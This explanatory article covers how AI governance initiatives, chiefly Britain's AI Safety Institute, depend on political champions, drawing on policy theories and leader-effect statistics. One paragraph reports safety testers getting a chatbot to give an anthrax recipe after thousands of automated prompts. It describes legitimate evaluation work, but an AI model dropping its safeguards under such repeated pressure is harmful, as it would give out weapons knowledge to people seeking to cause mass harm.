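# Dependence of AI governance initiatives on individual political champions

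## What it means for an AI initiative to depend on one person

Since 2023, governments have held summits on advanced artificial intelligence, founded institutes to test it and written rules for the companies that build it. Many of these measures began because one leader, minister or adviser wanted them. Rishi Sunak, British prime minister until July 2024, is the best-known example. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted the jobs that former ministers took, called him the "driving force" behind the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025).

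Sunak's initiatives fared differently after he left. A data protection bill from March 2023 never became law, and France remodelled the summit series around innovation. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which he launched in the same month as the summit, grew. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed £100 million for it until 2030. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, put the government's backing at £360 million. In October 2026, under the second prime minister since Sunak, ministers outlined plans for another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

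An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Araujo and colleagues compared the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that all were small technical bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation. Staff give a model tasks to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, whether it can act for long periods without a human, and whether it drops its safeguards under pressure. The institutes also research testing methods, help to write standards, and cooperate with companies and other governments. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused at first, but produced a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault.

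### Champions and the counterfactual

A champion is a person in or near government who commits their own authority, time or reputation to getting an initiative adopted or keeping it going. Approval alone doesn't count, because a minister can read out a friendly speech written by officials while committing almost none of these.

Champions work from three kinds of position. A leader has the authority to call a summit or create a department. A minister or official runs the work, as Peter Kyle did when he was the technology secretary responsible for AISI, and as Ian Hogarth does as its chair. An adviser has little beyond access to someone powerful. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, could do little more than object when Sunak's technology department was abolished in July 2026. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that he called the decision "a big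 mistake".

A champion exits by losing office, resigning, being dismissed or losing interest. A leader who stays in post but stops attending the initiative's meetings has therefore exited too. Loss of interest is the hardest kind of exit to spot because it has no date, and it matters most for work run from the centre of government. *The Heart of the Problem* (2021), a report on the British centre, argues that the power of the Cabinet Office and Number 10 ultimately depends on the prime minister's willingness to put personal time into them.

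Champion dependence is how much lower an initiative's chance of being adopted, or of continuing to work, would be without its champion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that person. Suppose a testing institute has a 60% chance of adoption with the prime minister's support, and would have had a 45% chance if he had never taken an interest (the numbers are invented). Its dependence on him is 15 percentage points, regardless of how much credit he gets afterwards.

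How much an initiative depends on its champion is mostly a matter of replaceability, the chance that someone else would take it up if the champion were absent. The evidence is mixed for the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The EU began designing its own AI institution in 2021, well before the Bletchley summit, and the resulting AI Office also evaluates advanced models, so some public testing of these models would probably exist without Sunak. The American and Japanese institutes are weaker evidence of this than they look, because Araujo and colleagues found that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced both. A large British institute as early as 2023 seems much less certain without him.

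An initiative can need its champion for adoption (the decision to do it at all), for protection (against later budget cuts, rival departments and reorganisations) or for content (its purpose). AISI may well have needed Sunak for adoption, but it received funding under two successors, so it turned out to have little need for his protection. The summits continued but lost much of their original content. His exit may not be the reason, since France was the host and could have chosen a different theme even if Sunak had still been in office.

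An exit can also happen without a change of governing party. Britain had both in July 2024, when Keir Starmer's Labour Party replaced Sunak's Conservatives. In July 2026, Starmer resigned and Andy Burnham, also Labour, took over without a general election (Los Angeles Times, *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). Sharing a party did little to protect Starmer's projects. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that Burnham scrapped the national digital ID scheme within days. Starmer had already dropped the compulsory version, which Burnham had publicly opposed, and Burnham ended the voluntary one as well.

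A champion can also stay while the government changes. In February 2025, seven months into Labour's term, Hogarth was speaking of the team "we've built" at AISI, and he was still its chair when Burnham became prime minister. British prime ministers, though, usually leave without an election. According to Premium Times' *UK gets new Prime Minister*, four of the six before Burnham got the job through a party contest, so anyone who watches only the election calendar will miss most of the risk.

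### What can happen after an exit

Five outcomes cover most cases, each with a test that an outsider can apply:

- Ended: the body or programme no longer exists, or the government has formally dropped the commitment.
- Left without resources: it exists on paper but lacks the money, staff or access to do its job.
- Redirected: a successor keeps it but changes what it is for, and the staff's work changes to match.
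- Continued: it does roughly the same work with roughly the same means.
- Strengthened: it does the same work with more money, wider access or a firmer legal footing than on the day the champion left.

The digital ID scheme ended. AISI shows that an initiative's resources include access as well as money. The institute sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and in September 2026 it wrote that Anthropic, one of the main American developers, had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could announce that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express'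 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If AISI had permanently lost access to new models, it could have had very little to test, even with a record budget.

Redirection is the outcome people are most likely to misjudge, because a new name is easier to see than a change in daily work. In February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI *Security* Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI at the time. It ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth insisted in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* that the focus had been on security from the start.

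Both men had reasons to stress continuity, so AISI's tests are better evidence than their word. In 2024 AISI tested models' ability to assist cyberattacks and act autonomously, their chemical and biological knowledge, and the strength of their safeguards. In May 2026 its staff were extracting anthrax recipes and hacking tips from models. This suggests that the core work continued, while the mandate dropped some peripheral topics and expanded to cover more crime. Given the extra money, "strengthened" describes the change better than "redirected".

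Whether an initiative counts as having survived its champion's departure also depends on when it is assessed. DSIT, which Sunak created in February 2023, survived his departure and the change of governing party intact, but Burnham broke it up two years later. A count taken in 2025 would have included it among the survivors.

### Legal footing

How easily a successor can produce one of the worse outcomes depends partly on a measure's legal footing, meaning the form in which it exists. These forms range roughly from those that one person can drop in an afternoon to those that can be dropped only with many people's consent.

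| Form | Who can undo it | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration or voluntary agreement | Any government or company that joined, for itself | It stops acting on the promise |
| US executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies) | A later president, alone | A new order |
| US agency guidance | The agency's head, often at the president's direction | Withdrawal of the document |
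| Office inside a department | In Britain, the prime minister; in the US, usually the department's head, unless a statute protects the office | A reorganisation or a new mandate |
| US agency rule | The agency, under review by the courts; Congress can also step in | Public notice, a period for comment and a reasoned explanation; or an act of Congress |
| Statute | The legislature | A later statute |
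| Treaty | Each state, for itself | Failure to ratify; after ratification, formal withdrawal |

The American case draws on two explainers from the Congressional Research Service. According to one, *Executive Orders*, an order doesn't lapse when the president who issued it leaves office. It binds agencies until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it, often the next president from the other party. In 1992, for example, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in 2009. Congress can stop these reversals by writing an order into statute, and it can also nullify an order that rests on powers it delegated.

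Agency rules take longer to repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) explains that an agency must generally repeat the public process it used to make a rule in order to repeal it, and that people harmed by the repeal can challenge it in court. However, a new president can freeze rules that are still pending, so a rule gives an initiative very little protection if its champion leaves before the final text is published.

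In Britain, placing an office inside a department gives it less security than it might seem. Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* describes few limits on a prime minister who wants to rearrange departments. The necessary order usually goes through Parliament unless MPs object. Prime ministers often create departments to signal a priority, as Sunak did with DSIT, which gives the next prime minister a reason to send a different signal. All three departments that Theresa May created in 2016 have since disappeared or changed shape. On 22 July 2026, two days after Burnham took office, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out how he would distribute DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office. Such moves are disruptive even when nobody wants to weaken the body concerned. Hogarth warned that random reorganisations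 make civil servants leave, and an official who helped to build one of May's departments thought it had taken about two years to work as a single organisation.

AISI's move brings it closer to the prime minister's authority. If *The Heart of the Problem* is right, that also makes it more vulnerable to a prime minister losing interest. AISI has no statute of its own to protect it if that happens. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* noted that Britain had still passed no dedicated AI law by August 2026.

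Even a binding treaty can commit governments to little. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a 46-country human rights body separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature. The EU, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Two years later only the EU had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Jimoh calls such a treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly a signal. Signing does oblige a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but a government that wants no further obligation can choose not to ratify.

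The ladder measures how much work a hostile successor would have to do to undo an initiative, not whether a successor will be hostile or whether the initiative will be funded. AISI has grown despite being on one of the lower rungs.

### Planning around a champion, and the evidence for doing so

People who plan AI policy often work towards intermediate goals, which are nearer-term policy results that they expect to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. One example is government testing of models before release. Robustness analysis checks whether such a goal is worth pursuing across very different futures. The planner writes down several futures, for instance one in which advanced AI arrives in three years and one in which it takes twenty, or one with a cooperative White House and one without. For each, the planner estimates how likely the goal is to succeed and how much good it would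 do, and gives less weight to a goal that does well in only one future. The futures should also differ in who holds office, especially in a country that has had seven prime ministers in a decade. If a goal can succeed only while one particular person is in post, the planner should count on it less the more likely that person is to leave and the harder they are to replace.

That amount is hard to estimate because no evidence directly shows what would have happened without the person. Official credit is the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest. ACOBA's use of "driving force" to describe Sunak is good evidence that he pushed hard for the summit, but it doesn't show what another prime minister would have done in the same year, with the same companies asking for meetings.

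Case histories work better because they can show who made a decision, who resisted it and what changed after the exit. But too much often changes at once to isolate the effect of the exit. Britain changed both its leader and its governing party in July 2024, and ACOBA cited in its letter a "significant shift in the economic and geopolitical climate" since then. The handover from Starmer to Burnham is a cleaner comparison because the party stayed the same, but it is only a single case. Case histories also favour initiatives that got far enough to leave a record. A proposal that died because no champion picked it up may leave no trace, so case histories may understate how much initiatives depend on a champion to be adopted.

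Statistical studies that average over many leaders can show whether leaders matter in general, and they are most convincing when a leader's exit had nothing to do with the policy, as with a death in office. They are of little use for judging a particular institute, and AI initiatives are too few and too young for a study of their own. Theories of durability suggest what to look for, such as a budget line or an organised group of beneficiaries, but not how large the effects are. Older fields such as nuclear security, unlike AI, have existed long enough for several champions to arrive and leave. How far their record applies to AI depends on whether the same things sustain the work in both, and in AI, private companies control much of the access that the work needs.

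## Theories of why initiatives outlast their sponsors or end with them

Adoption and survival need separate explanations, because the person who gets an initiative adopted may be of little help in sustaining it. Political scientists have studied adoption for much longer than survival. Their best-known account of adoption is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on his study of the US federal government.

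### How a proposal gets its chance

Kingdon built on a 1972 theory that compared organisations to garbage cans, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers arrive separately and meet largely by chance. In his version, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, three streams run through government at once. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or bad feedback on an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue about whether they would work. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood change what people in power want.

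The streams move at different speeds. Cairney (2018) stresses in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that politicians' attention jumps quickly from one issue to the next, while a proposal for major change can take years or decades to win acceptance among specialists. Anyone who starts drafting when the crisis arrives is therefore too late. In the successful cases, a proposal is ready when attention turns to a problem it could plausibly solve and the people in office have a motive to act. A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in the proposal, then connects the three streams. Kingdon called the period in which this is possible a policy window. If nobody makes the connection before the window closes, the proposal is set aside again. Kingdon's term "policy entrepreneur" is broader than "champion" because it also covers lobbyists and academics far from power.

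A 2015 model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé describes, splits the policy window in two. An agenda window produces a worked-out proposal, and a decision window determines whether it passes. Party numbers and vetoes matter much more in the decision window. Sunak's data protection bill got through the agenda window but not the decision window, so a fully drafted measure can fail because its champion leaves between the two.

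Replaceability therefore depends partly on how long the window stays open. If substitutes turn up at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that at least one turns up during a window of T years is 1 − e^(−λT). Suppose one turns up every two years on average (an invented figure). The chance of a replacement is then 22% in a six-month window and 78% in a three-year window. A person who would be easy to replace on an issue that stays prominent for years can therefore be nearly indispensable to a measure that has to pass soon after a crisis.

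A proposal that loses its champion and misses a window may get another within a few years, since elections were the most frequent source of windows in a study of Canadian politics that Cairney cites. In that case the champion's exit only delays the proposal. The delay matters much more if the measure has to be in place before a particular AI system arrives.

It also matters which stream opened the window. Marc Hudson quotes the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis as saying that when a problem opens the window, policymakers look for a solution. When politics opens it, for instance through a change of leader, they often start with a pet policy and look for a problem to attach it to. A pet policy should depend more on its champion, because the next leader will favor different policies, whereas whoever was in office would have to face an AI accident.

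Kingdon gave individuals a fairly modest role. He compared policy entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who need skill but can't make the waves. Cairney's review of later research found that they can have more influence in small systems. In London, for example, the mayor both framed the case for a road congestion charge and was the person it had to persuade. British policy on advanced AI in 2023 was arguably closer to the London case than to Kingdon's Washington, since the field was new and a prime minister could set up an institute without legislation.

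In a 2009 article on policy entrepreneurship, Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman identified four activities of policy entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs read their political surroundings closely, define problems in ways that draw other people in, build teams, and lead by example, which can mean running a small version of the idea so that it looks less risky. Many ambitious officials can do these things, but far fewer can call a summit of world leaders. A leader's authority passes automatically to the next holder of the office, who may not be as interested in using it.

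Some tactics that help an initiative get adopted may hurt its survival, because opponents whom the champion excluded are still opposed after the champion leaves. Signé reports research by Johannesson and Qvist on entrepreneurs who exclude opponents from discussions, limit scrutiny of the controversial parts, and get decision-makers to commit one piece at a time. These tactics work best in temporary or exceptional arrangements, and summits and task forces fit that description.

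### What holds a reform in place

Eric Patashnik starts from that leftover opposition in *Reforms at Risk*, a 2008 book on what happens to major American reforms after they pass. He studied general-interest reforms, which serve a broad public or make government more rational. These usually lack a powerful lobby, as Kelman (2008) noted in a review, *How to sustain reforms*, and they often run against the interests of groups that have one. Government testing of AI models looks like this kind of reform.

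Patashnik argues that passing a reform doesn't ensure it lasts, because the majority that passed it will lose power and its opponents will regroup. A reform lasts when it changes the politics around it. It can break up the institutions through which its opponents used to get what they wanted, and it can create groups with a stake in keeping it, such as people who receive benefits or firms that have made investments they can't easily reverse.

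Airline deregulation abolished the agency that ran the old system and gave airlines a stake in the new one. Until 1978 that agency, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Its chairman, Alfred Kahn, wanted to give up those powers, and Senator Ted Kennedy sponsored the law that did it. Samuel, in *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, notes that this law also abolished the Board. An airline that missed the old protection then had no agency to lobby for its return, and its competitors were investing in routes and fleets on the assumption that the market would stay open. Many employees lost their jobs, and several airlines went bankrupt, including Pan Am, according to TR News (2018). Passengers, however, gained. Kahn (1987), hardly a neutral source, put the rise in the average fare per mile over ten years at 28.5% below the rise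 in consumer prices in *Blame Uncle Sam Where Deregulation of Airlines Has Created a Big Mess*. Despite the job losses and bankruptcies, Congress never brought the Board back.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, was eroded after it passed. Ronald Reagan, Senator Bob Packwood and Representative Dan Rostenkowski beat hundreds of lobbyists to close or cut dozens of tax breaks, and used the revenue to lower rates, but they didn't change Congress's habit of handing out tax breaks. From the late 1980s both parties created new ones, including for capital gains, education savings and the energy industry, and the coalition behind the reform broke up. Mehrotra and Bayer, two later writers on tax law, also conclude that the act "gradually unraveled".

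In both cases, at least one champion stayed in office for years. Kahn left the Board in 1978, but Kennedy remained in the Senate for decades. Packwood and Rostenkowski were both in Congress until 1995, well after the tax reform had begun to erode, so having champions in office was not enough to protect it. Two cases can't show how often that is true, but they are a reason to ask what a champion has changed before asking how long the champion will stay.

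Laws and programmes seem to be most at risk in their first decade. Patashnik, in Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), describes a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead of 111 notable repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law was signed and then fell sharply, and laws passed by one party alone were more vulnerable than laws with support from both. In a 2021 interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Patashnik cited a separate estimate that a US programme has about a 1% chance of outright termination in each of its first ten years. That estimate excludes programmes that survive in altered form, and alteration was more common than termination. AISI will be in its first decade until November 2033.

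AISI also has trouble building a constituency. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that Lyndon Johnson could count on older Americans to defend Medicare, the public health insurance he created for them. Patashnik told Grossmann that coalitions are much harder to build around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even when the rules do a great deal of good, because people can't see the benefit. People spared an AI-assisted cyberattack can't see the benefit either. The IBM Center for The Business of Government concludes from Patashnik's cases that strong administrative capacity isn't enough to make a reform last, so competence doesn't solve this problem.

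*How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of US state referendums, seriously challenges the idea that policies build their own support. It found no evidence that they do, or that people change their minds in response to a policy. The explanation that best fitted its data was that people stop paying attention, so a policy stays because nobody with the power to remove it is still thinking about it.

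If that is right, getting a measure adopted matters more than building a coalition for it, and a champion's contribution can last long after the champion is forgotten. This is less reassuring for AI initiatives than for most, since politicians are unlikely to stop thinking about AI. Referendums are also an imperfect guide to institutes that need a new budget every year, since these, unlike bans, can't survive neglect.

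### Protection by design

A founder who doubts that supporters will appear can try to make the body hard to attack. The political scientist Terry Moe explained why in a 1989 essay, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*: whoever creates an agency knows that opponents will one day run it. So the founders give its head a fixed term, which stops a new president from installing a loyalist on the first day. They may also put a board in charge, with seats for both parties, and write the agency's duties into a detailed statute. David Lewis called this insulation in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) and tested whether insulated agencies live longer.

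Insulating an agency has immediate drawbacks for its founders. A fixed term protects the agency's head from them as well as from their successors. Boards make decisions slowly, and detailed duties stop staff from adapting. Moe added that founders usually need some of their opponents' votes, and opponents who hope the agency will fail will ask for a structure that makes it work badly, which may partly explain why some agencies are cumbersome.

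Rigidity is probably a bigger drawback in AI than in other fields. Stix (2021) warned in *Foundations for the Future* that new AI institutions would be hard to change once established, and that nobody could forecast what governance the technology would later need. AISI added a team on criminal misuse 15 months after its founding. If a statute had limited AISI to a fixed list of tasks, ministers would have needed Parliament's agreement to add that team.

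On this theory, founders who expect to lose power soon should insulate their initiatives the most. Sunak's party was far behind in the polls in 2023, yet he did not establish AISI in statute. He may simply have been in a hurry, or a statute may offer less protection in Britain, where a new government with a majority can repeal one much more easily than an American president can. The case still counts against the theory if "founders" is meant to include prime ministers.

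Even in the United States, insulation does not protect an institution from losing its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own technology think tank, had a statute and a board split evenly between the parties. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they closed it by ending its funding, without needing to repeal the statute.

### Would someone else have done it?

All of these theories give individuals a causal role. The opposing view is that champions are mostly a product of circumstances. A problem grows until government has to respond, several politicians could lead the response, and the one who happens to be in the right job gets the credit. On this view, removing the champion would change only who announces the initiative and perhaps when.

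Airline deregulation shows the appeal and limits of this argument. The economist Lucile Keyes argued for deregulation as early as 1949, according to the Hoover Institution. It quotes Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's observation that officeholders under pressure choose quickly from ideas that are already available. By the 1970s, deregulation was an idea anyone could take up. Samuel adds that it was never simply a Democratic project, despite the attention to Kennedy and Kahn. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, argues that a good economic theory of regulation should also explain deregulation, without relying so heavily on reformers and the economists who advised them.

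On the other hand, the idea had been available for 29 years before Congress acted on it. Structural demand may explain why Congress did something in the inflationary 1970s. It explains less well why Congress abolished the Board outright instead of loosening a few rules, and Patashnik attributes much of the reform's survival to that abolition. Even when there is structural demand for some response, the content of that response can depend heavily on one person.

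In AI the demand may come less from voters than from companies. According to Signé, Khanal and colleagues call the big technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can influence all of Kingdon's streams at once (which problems get attention, which solutions look feasible, and what politicians want). Signé also reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media preceded attention in Congress, but only on the economic side of AI, not its ethics. A champion for AI and jobs may therefore be easier to replace than one for a technical or ethical cause that attracts little public attention.

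AISI grew under two later prime ministers without a statute or a large constituency, which fits the structural view better than Patashnik's or Moe's. But its chair, Hogarth, stayed throughout, so its growth also fits the view that an initiative needs a champion, though not necessarily the prime minister.

Better evidence would distinguish between these views. For adoption, the most useful cases are proposals whose champion died or fell ill shortly before the decision. If demand drives adoption, someone else should get them passed at about the same time. Close votes offer a similar test. Demand for a measure that barely failed was nearly the same as for one that barely passed, so if demand drives adoption, the failed measure should pass soon afterwards. Drafts and budget bids from rival politicians would also help, if they date from before the champion took an interest.

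The best test of these theories of survival is a successor's attempt to cut an initiative. If firms or users defend it and win, that supports Patashnik. If equally unpopular bodies fare differently depending on their legal protection, that supports Moe and Lewis. A body that survives only because no successor tries to cut it provides very little evidence about either explanation.

### When the successor wants to use the machinery

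A successor may keep an initiative running but use it for ends its founders would have hated, in which case making it durable was a mistake. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, analyses this worry mathematically. The analysis concerns government offices that use AI to help decide cases, such as benefit claims or enforcement actions, rather than institutes that test AI models.

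A government that uses AI in such work has to build review procedures around it, with thresholds, records and standard justifications. In Peterson's model, these procedures sort proposed actions into those that pass and those that trigger a challenge. Clear sorting helps honest overseers, but it also lets a later government with bad intentions submit a doubtful action, see why it was challenged, reword it and try again until it passes. The model has three stages: earlier governments set the safeguards, a government under pressure to modernise adopts the AI system, and a successor inherits it. The successor has a fixed probability of being an autocrat.

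Let *x* be the share of official decisions that run through the system and *s* the degree of standardisation. The chance that an autocratic successor finds at least one damaging action that passes review is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η·x·s)),

where μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist anyway and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the procedures, given the safeguards. With invented values of μ₀ = 0.1 and η = 1, a small and loosely standardised system (x = 0.2, s = 0.5) gives an 18% chance. A large and highly standardised one (x = 0.8, s = 0.9) gives 56%.

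Standardisation also makes blatant lawbreaking easier to catch, so a low level of it can reduce the total risk. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as procedures mature while gaming them keeps getting easier, so past some point more standardisation can do more harm than good. In an extension of the model, a later democratic government repairs only part of what it inherits because full repair does not seem worthwhile. The remedies are limits on how many versions an official can submit, separation between the people who review decisions and those who carry them out, and quick ways to reverse an abuse.

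Peterson offers no data, and these results depend on his assumptions that the adopting government acts in good faith, that safeguards don't change when the system expands, and that weak points in different offices are independent of each other. Clearer rules must also leave most of the legal grey area in place. Peterson concedes that if they shrink it fast enough, the harmful effect weakens or disappears. The paper's predictions are all untested, including the central one that contested actions that still clear procedure will be more common after a change of power where AI-run review is broader and more standardised.

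How far this applies to AI safety bodies depends on their powers. AISI approves nothing, so it has no approval standard for a hostile minister to learn. A licensing authority that could block an AI model's release would have one, and a successor might use it to favour friendly companies without breaking any rules. The theoretical model also includes only democrats and autocrats, leaving out the more common case of a lawful successor who has other priorities.

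Making a body durable helps its founder if the likely successor would otherwise let it lapse, but backfires if that successor would misuse it. The more coercive the body's powers, the more weight the risk of misuse deserves.

| Theory | What it predicts after the champion's exit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams | A proposal still awaiting adoption stalls until a new entrepreneur finds an open window | It passes on schedule with nobody new behind it |
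| Patashnik on reform durability | The measure lasts if it has created defenders or broken up the old institutions; otherwise it erodes | Measures without defenders survive determined attacks |
| Fading attention | The measure stays while nobody looks at it again | Successors leave it alone even while the issue is prominent |
| Political insulation | Fixed terms, boards and statutes slow a hostile successor, though they can't guarantee money | Unprotected bodies survive hostile successors just as often |
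| Structural demand | Someone else takes over, and little changes while the problem remains pressing | Similar proposals fail wherever a champion leaves by accident |
| Peterson's model | The machinery survives and an autocratic successor exploits it; later repair is only partial | Contested actions clear review no more often where the machinery is larger and more standardised |

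## Statistical studies of what happens when leaders leave

Countries have changed leaders well over a thousand times since 1945, which is enough for statisticians to check what else tends to change with them. Comparing the years before and after each exit can mislead, because leaders rarely leave at random. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom than in a recession, and coups are rarer when growth is high. If the economy does better under a successor, the earlier slump may have caused the change of leader. Studies of AI initiatives face the same problem. A prime minister may lose both the office and the power to fund new institutes because their party is collapsing.

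### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office, because a heart attack or a plane crash removes a leader at a moment unrelated to the state of the economy. Economists call this a natural experiment because chance, rather than a researcher, determines when the leader leaves. Jones and Olken assembled data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since a failing economy can provoke one, and another 20 deaths whose effect on growth they couldn't estimate, which left 57 deaths to study.

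For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth jumps around anyway, so they also needed to know how big a difference to expect if leaders had no effect. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², the difference between two averages of T years each has variance 2σ²/T. They divided each squared difference by that amount and took the mean over all Z deaths:

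J = (1/Z) · Σ (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T)

PRE and POST are the two growth averages. J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and larger if they do. It was 1.31, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 6% of the time (p = 0.057).

Their second test makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves. They ranked the change in growth at each death against the changes in the same country around other years. If leaders don't matter, a death is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. More deaths than this would predict fell near the top or the bottom (p = 0.017).

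To turn J into an effect size, let θ be the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and let ρ be the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. Then

θ = σ · √((J − 1) / (T(1 − ρ))).

With σ at 6 percentage points, T at five years and ρ at zero, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is large. ρ is closely related to replaceability. If the successor is much like the dead leader, ρ is near 1 and growth barely changes after the death, however powerful the office is. A finding of "no effect" can therefore mean that leaders are powerless or that they are interchangeable, and this method can't separate the two explanations.

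The result passes some sensible checks. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken treated each death as if it had happened five years earlier, and growth in the previous year did not predict deaths. The evidence is stronger (p = 0.004 on the ranking test) for the 47 leaders who had been in office for at least two years. But it weakens to p = 0.17 on the same test when they skip the first two years after each death, so their phrase "robust evidence" slightly overstates the result.

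Growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But the average change across all the deaths was almost exactly zero, because some countries lost a good leader and others lost a bad one. Looking only at the average would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that leaders don't matter.

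The effect came from autocracies, which limits its relevance to AI policy in Britain and the United States. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00, the value expected by chance, for the 22 democratic leaders. Even among autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the 15 who ruled with them. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but Jones and Olken found no convincing change in government spending, trade or war.

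### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and a sudden death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduced a test that uses every leader, including those who lost elections or retired.

Suppose a country grows by 4%, 4% and 1% in three years, with leader A governing for the first two and leader B for the third. If we credit each leader with their own average, the leaders "explain" all of the variation in growth, but leaders who did nothing could get the same credit by serving at the right time. So Berry and Fowler shuffle the order in which leaders served, keeping each leader's years together, and check how well the shuffled order fits the growth data. In this example, the only other order puts B in the first year and A in the next two, and the share of variation explained drops to 25%. The true order fits better,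 which is a hint that A and B really differed. With only two possible orders, that would happen half the time by luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation with 153 countries and more than a century of data.

Data on American mayors show why the shuffling is necessary. Mayors appear to explain 61% of the variation in local employment, but the figure is also 61% when their dates in office are shuffled and they can't have had any effect.

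World leaders' true terms explained 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% for shuffled terms, and only three of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the true terms. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They also estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is nearly identical to Jones and Olken's figure. The two studies aren't independent, because they share many countries and decades, but their methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement lends the estimate some support.

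In countries that were democracies throughout, Berry and Fowler found almost no evidence of leader effects (p = 0.51). The question isn't settled, though. They note that William Easterly and Steven Pennings, using another method, found that leader effects varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. Berry and Fowler also point out that elections may pick leaders of similar quality, in which case replacing one elected leader with another would change little even if the job mattered a great deal.

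Democratic leaders can found an institute much more easily than they can change economic growth, so narrower outcomes are a better guide to AI policy. US governors had no detectable effect on income or employment in their states, but they did affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime. Differences between governors explained about 18% of the variation in federal aid and property crime. Mayors had no detectable effect on anything Berry and Fowler measured, including the number of city employees and their pay. Miller, in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, applied the same test to the chief judges of state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal leadership affects consensus on the court. These results fit the idea that individuals matter where the office has direct control. A prime minister deciding whether to have an AI institute is closer to a governor setting a budget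 than to a chief judge trying to get colleagues to agree. However, the test often misses small effects and had relatively little statistical power for mayors, so the difference between offices may be smaller than it appears.

The governors also provide rare evidence on whether the person matters apart from the party. When Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, governors' effects on public finance and crime hardly changed, so governors of the same party seem to differ a lot. But the adjustment removes only the average gap across all states. If the parties are further apart in some states than in others, part of the remaining effect is still due to party.

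These studies don't show which leaders mattered. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Decades of national accounts are usually not enough to distinguish a good head of government from a lucky one, so the record of a single institute is not enough to make that distinction for Sunak.

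### How long agencies last

A planner also needs to know how long the things leaders create tend to last. Government agencies close more often than political scientists long thought. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study encouraged the view that agencies almost never die by counting only 27 deaths among 421 American agencies. But his sample left out every agency that was founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it undercounted deaths.

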